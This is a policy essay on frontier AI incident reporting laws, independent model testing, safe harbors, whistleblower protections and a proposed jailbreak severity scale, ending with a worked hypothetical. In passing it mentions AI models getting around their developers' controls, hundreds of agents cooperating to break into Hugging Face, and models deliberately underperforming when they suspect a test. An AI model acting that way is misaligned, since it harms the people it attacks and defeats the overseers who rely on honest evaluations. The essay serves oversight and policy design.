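New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private citizens can't sue under the act.

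The attorney general can seek those penalties for false statements as well as missing reports, which could be a problem when a company has only three days to report. When Anthropic published a report on its July incidents after a week's work, it missed one incident and later withdrew much of its explanation for the others. Companies would need to be able to correct honest mistakes without penalty, or their lawyers would cut the first report to almost nothing.

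Illinois has passed a similar law, which its emergency management agency will administer, according to the accounting firm KPMG. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favors light regulation, called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

By early December 2026, no federal statute had overridden these laws, and no court is known to have blocked them. But the Trump administration has tried to discourage state rules. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, among others. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July, would let the government suspend dangerous models. It would also set national standards for audits and incident reporting to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's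 *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

A federal duty to report could coexist with the state ones. California lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equally strict federal standard, and New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A company could then file one federal report. But if Congress overrode the state laws and a court later struck down the federal duty, companies might not have to report to anyone in the United States.

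### Reporting what happened, and looking for it

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, then checks what they claim. The checking is the weaker part so far, because Cal OES receives summaries only of the internal assessments a developer chooses to make. A developer can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing its models less thoroughly.

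LawAI has proposed amendments that would require developers to report certain events whether or not anyone was harmed, including a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, or unauthorized access to an unreleased model's weights. Developers would also have to report near misses, and incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including ones still in training. Officials could add new categories without waiting for the legislature.

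It is much easier to establish that a model broke into another company's server than that the break-in increased the risk of catastrophe, so a company that must report break-ins would find it harder to persuade itself that it has nothing to report. LawAI would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so failing to look would itself break the law. Regulators would still have to decide what is reasonable for a company with hundreds of millions of transcripts, but they could at least compare one developer's monitoring with another's.

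LawAI's proposal would let Cal OES compel records and testimony, bring in outside experts to examine a company's systems, and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. The investigation at OpenAI shows why these powers might matter. The company let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the Hugging Face break-in, but only for activity between June 26 and July 13. The groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded, Mission Local reported. An agency with power to investigate could ask what happened to the warning signs that OpenAI staff had seen in May.

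Such powers can also discourage reporting, because a company that files a report might receive a subpoena as a result. A reasonable compromise would let investigators pursue any evidence they find but reserve the heaviest penalties for companies that hide incidents or destroy records.

### Why a public threshold needs independent tests

A published threshold would apply the same rule to every developer. It would also end the worry that even a mild finding might delay a release under the secret American framework.

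But companies could also use the threshold to tell which results are worth hiding. In the earlier example, a company lost 100 from a restriction, gained 10 from disclosure, and lost another 50 if a finding it had hidden came out. Suppose that under a public rule, mild findings never bring a restriction and serious ones always do. The company would then gain 10 by disclosing a mild finding. It would lose 90 by disclosing a serious one, but only 30 on average by staying silent if there is a one-in-five chance of discovery (0.2 × 150). It would publish the mild finding and hide the serious one, much as American companies mostly confessed minor pollution violations.

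A company can expect to lose more by staying silent than by reporting only when the chance of discovery exceeds 60%. Independent testers could raise the chance above that level for problems that show up when someone probes the model. They would also remove much of the advantage a company gains by not testing its own models, since it would face the restriction anyway and might prefer to find the problem first.

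The rules for such testing are still incomplete. SB 813, a California law that Newsom signed this year, will have the state approve independent organizations to assess models, but it doesn't require developers to use them. The approval criteria are due in May 2027. A second law, AB 1405, sets up a compulsory registry of AI auditors from 2029, Moses noted. The November recommendations would make independent testing compulsory. Under the White House accord, companies hire their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. A state could avoid this by assigning testers to companies and collecting a fee to pay for them.

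Developers could still try to game a published threshold, for example by training a model to score just below it. Officials can make this harder by publishing the level of ability that matters but keeping the test problems secret. They could also change the problems regularly and check a sample of models after release. None of this would catch a model that deliberately performs badly when it suspects a test. A secret threshold has the same weakness, and it also prevents developers and the public from telling whether officials treat similar models alike.

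### Keeping reports confidential

Developers will tell testers more if the testers can't punish them. American pilots report to NASA for this reason. The same issue arises in Germany, which is setting up an AI security institute that will start out inside two agencies with enforcement powers. LawAI warned that developers might withhold confidential access because one of the agencies, the Federal Network Agency, could use what they shared to ask the European Commission to act against them. It suggested that the institute give the two agencies only general findings about risks, without naming developers.

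Under strict separation, testers at the institute who discovered that a model was dangerous might have to keep this from the officials who could stop its release. A better rule would let testers keep routine findings to themselves but require them to pass on anything above a published level of danger. Developers would then know beforehand which findings could reach a regulator.

Confidentiality can also leave the public knowing less if private reports replace published ones. California's annual summary will do little to help, because it will combine incidents and leave out names. LawAI proposes letting Cal OES send confidential alerts to other developers with the same weakness and promptly publish anonymized versions of urgent findings. But there are so few frontier developers that readers would often guess which one was responsible.

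A law could limit the secrecy by requiring companies to publish a report once they fixed the problem, or after a set period such as 90 days, unless the regulator granted an extension. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its biological weapons filters four months after it ended, so a 90-day limit would have required it to publish somewhat sooner.

### Safe harbors that don't excuse negligence

A safe harbor lowers the penalty for companies that report their own problems. The EU already has a weak version, since a report there doesn't count as an admission. LawAI suggested that the AI Office could go further by treating companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and monitoring them instead of fining them. California's SB 813 gives some protection to companies that submit to an audit. If someone later sues over harm from the model, a court can consider the audit but isn't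 bound by it.

A safe harbor for reporting could let a careless company escape blame by confessing. It would be reasonable to reward OpenAI for admitting to the Hugging Face attack so quickly in July, but not to excuse it for missing the warning signs in May. The safe harbor could therefore cover a failure that a company reports promptly, but not any earlier warnings that it recklessly ignored. It also shouldn't prevent victims from suing.

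Officials could promise to start with the narrowest restriction that would work, though they can't promise to leave a dangerous model alone. Suppose this reduces the cost of a restriction from 100 to 60 for a company that reports the problem itself. Disclosing a serious finding then costs 50, and the company would do better to report it whenever the chance of discovery is above one in three, rather than above 60%. A modest discount combined with modestly better testing could make reporting worthwhile even if neither would be enough alone.

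### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees who report dangers can make concealment riskier for a company, even when outsiders have no access. SB 53 protects some of these employees, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a software engineer who happened to notice agents messaging each other might not be protected.

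The law also protects reports only to certain recipients, such as the state attorney general, federal authorities and some people inside the company, but not outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and one of them said the dispute concerned how he had communicated with the evaluator METR. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, and a whistleblower law shouldn't let employees share trade secrets with anyone they like. But once a company has brought in an evaluator to investigate an incident, a law could protect employees who answer the evaluator's questions truthfully, as long as the evaluator has to keep the answers confidential.

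### A common scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic has published a draft of the jailbreak severity scale that it began working on after the June shutdown. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores, which measure what the attacker gains, how broadly the jailbreak works, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover.

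If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the four scores produce a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for example if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but they can't lower it. This makes it harder for a developer to argue for a milder rating.

The scale measures a jailbreak's danger against the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have rated highly. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. This approach treats models with equal abilities equally, but if several companies release models that can find dangerous flaws, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what the others already offer.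 Scores would then fall as the overall danger rose, so officials would also need a limit on what the industry as a whole can make available.

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank on national security, proposed a similar scale that also usefully distinguishes jailbreaks that work only for a single question from those that work throughout a long task the model carries out on its own. The paper also proposed that Commerce's testing center and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. That would be better than letting a developer or its rival score the developer's product.

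Such comparisons might have changed how officials saw Fable 5. CNAS noted that in April the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 was narrower. The United States is not known to have restricted GPT-5.5 afterward, though that model was also somewhat less capable than Mythos, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem quickly.

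### A legal power to block releases

A scale only measures severity, so someone still needs the authority to act on the result. Anthropic has called for a statute that would let the government block unsafe releases. Commerce had just shut the company down, which showed that officials could already take its models offline. A statute would at least make them explain such decisions and apply the same test to Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic could also benefit commercially, since a large company can afford lengthy reviews more easily than a small one. A law could reduce that advantage by covering only models above the published threshold and having the government pay for the first review.

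Emergencies are the strongest argument for leaving officials some discretion. A law written in 2025 would probably not have anticipated 700 agents cooperating to attack Hugging Face. If a jailbreak were helping someone break into a power grid, few people would want officials to wait for a hearing. A statute could allow an immediate order on preliminary evidence. Unlike Commerce's June letter, the order would expire within days unless officials published their reasons and a judge could review them.

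### One jailbreak under two systems

Suppose a law lets anyone who discovers a jailbreak report it to a government testing center, which must give the developer the details within a day. The center then has three days to reproduce the jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate its severity. If the rating is low, the developer has a month to fix the problem. A high rating limits the model to verified users until the developer fixes the problem, and a critical rating suspends the model. The developer can appeal to a judge, who must rule within a week.

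Suppose Amazon reports its finding under the statute on Thursday, June 11. Anthropic would have the technique by Friday. In reality, it had 90 minutes that day to withdraw its models and no details of the threat. Over the weekend, the center would probably find that GPT-5.5 and other models could identify the same flaws, as Anthropic found later that month. If so, the jailbreak would score zero on Sunday, and Fable 5 would stay on the market while Anthropic improved its classifier.

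The center would also have to address the officials' real worry, that someone with a harder target might get more out of the model. It would try the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 could find. If that worked, the score might be high enough that the center would limit Fable 5 to verified users on Sunday. The limit would apply to both Americans and foreigners, since an American criminal could exploit the jailbreak too. Mythos 5 would not need a new restriction because only selected partners could use it. Anthropic could appeal, but it would have to argue about the test results, and the judge would rule by the following Sunday. The actual controls lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on them.

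The statute would be slower in the worst case. If the jailbreak really had exposed the full abilities of Mythos 5, attackers could have used it for three days while the center worked, unless officials issued an emergency order. They might well have issued one that Friday, given how many companies were calling them. The order would have expired within days, and to extend it, officials would have had to publish a score that Anthropic, Amazon and independent researchers could check.

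Under the statute, the next developer to find a narrow jailbreak in its own model could also estimate the consequences of reporting it. It could run the comparison with other models itself, see that the score was low, and expect to spend a month on a fix. After June 2026, a developer had to consider that all users had lost access to two models after a similar finding, and that nobody had published a rule explaining when this would happen again.
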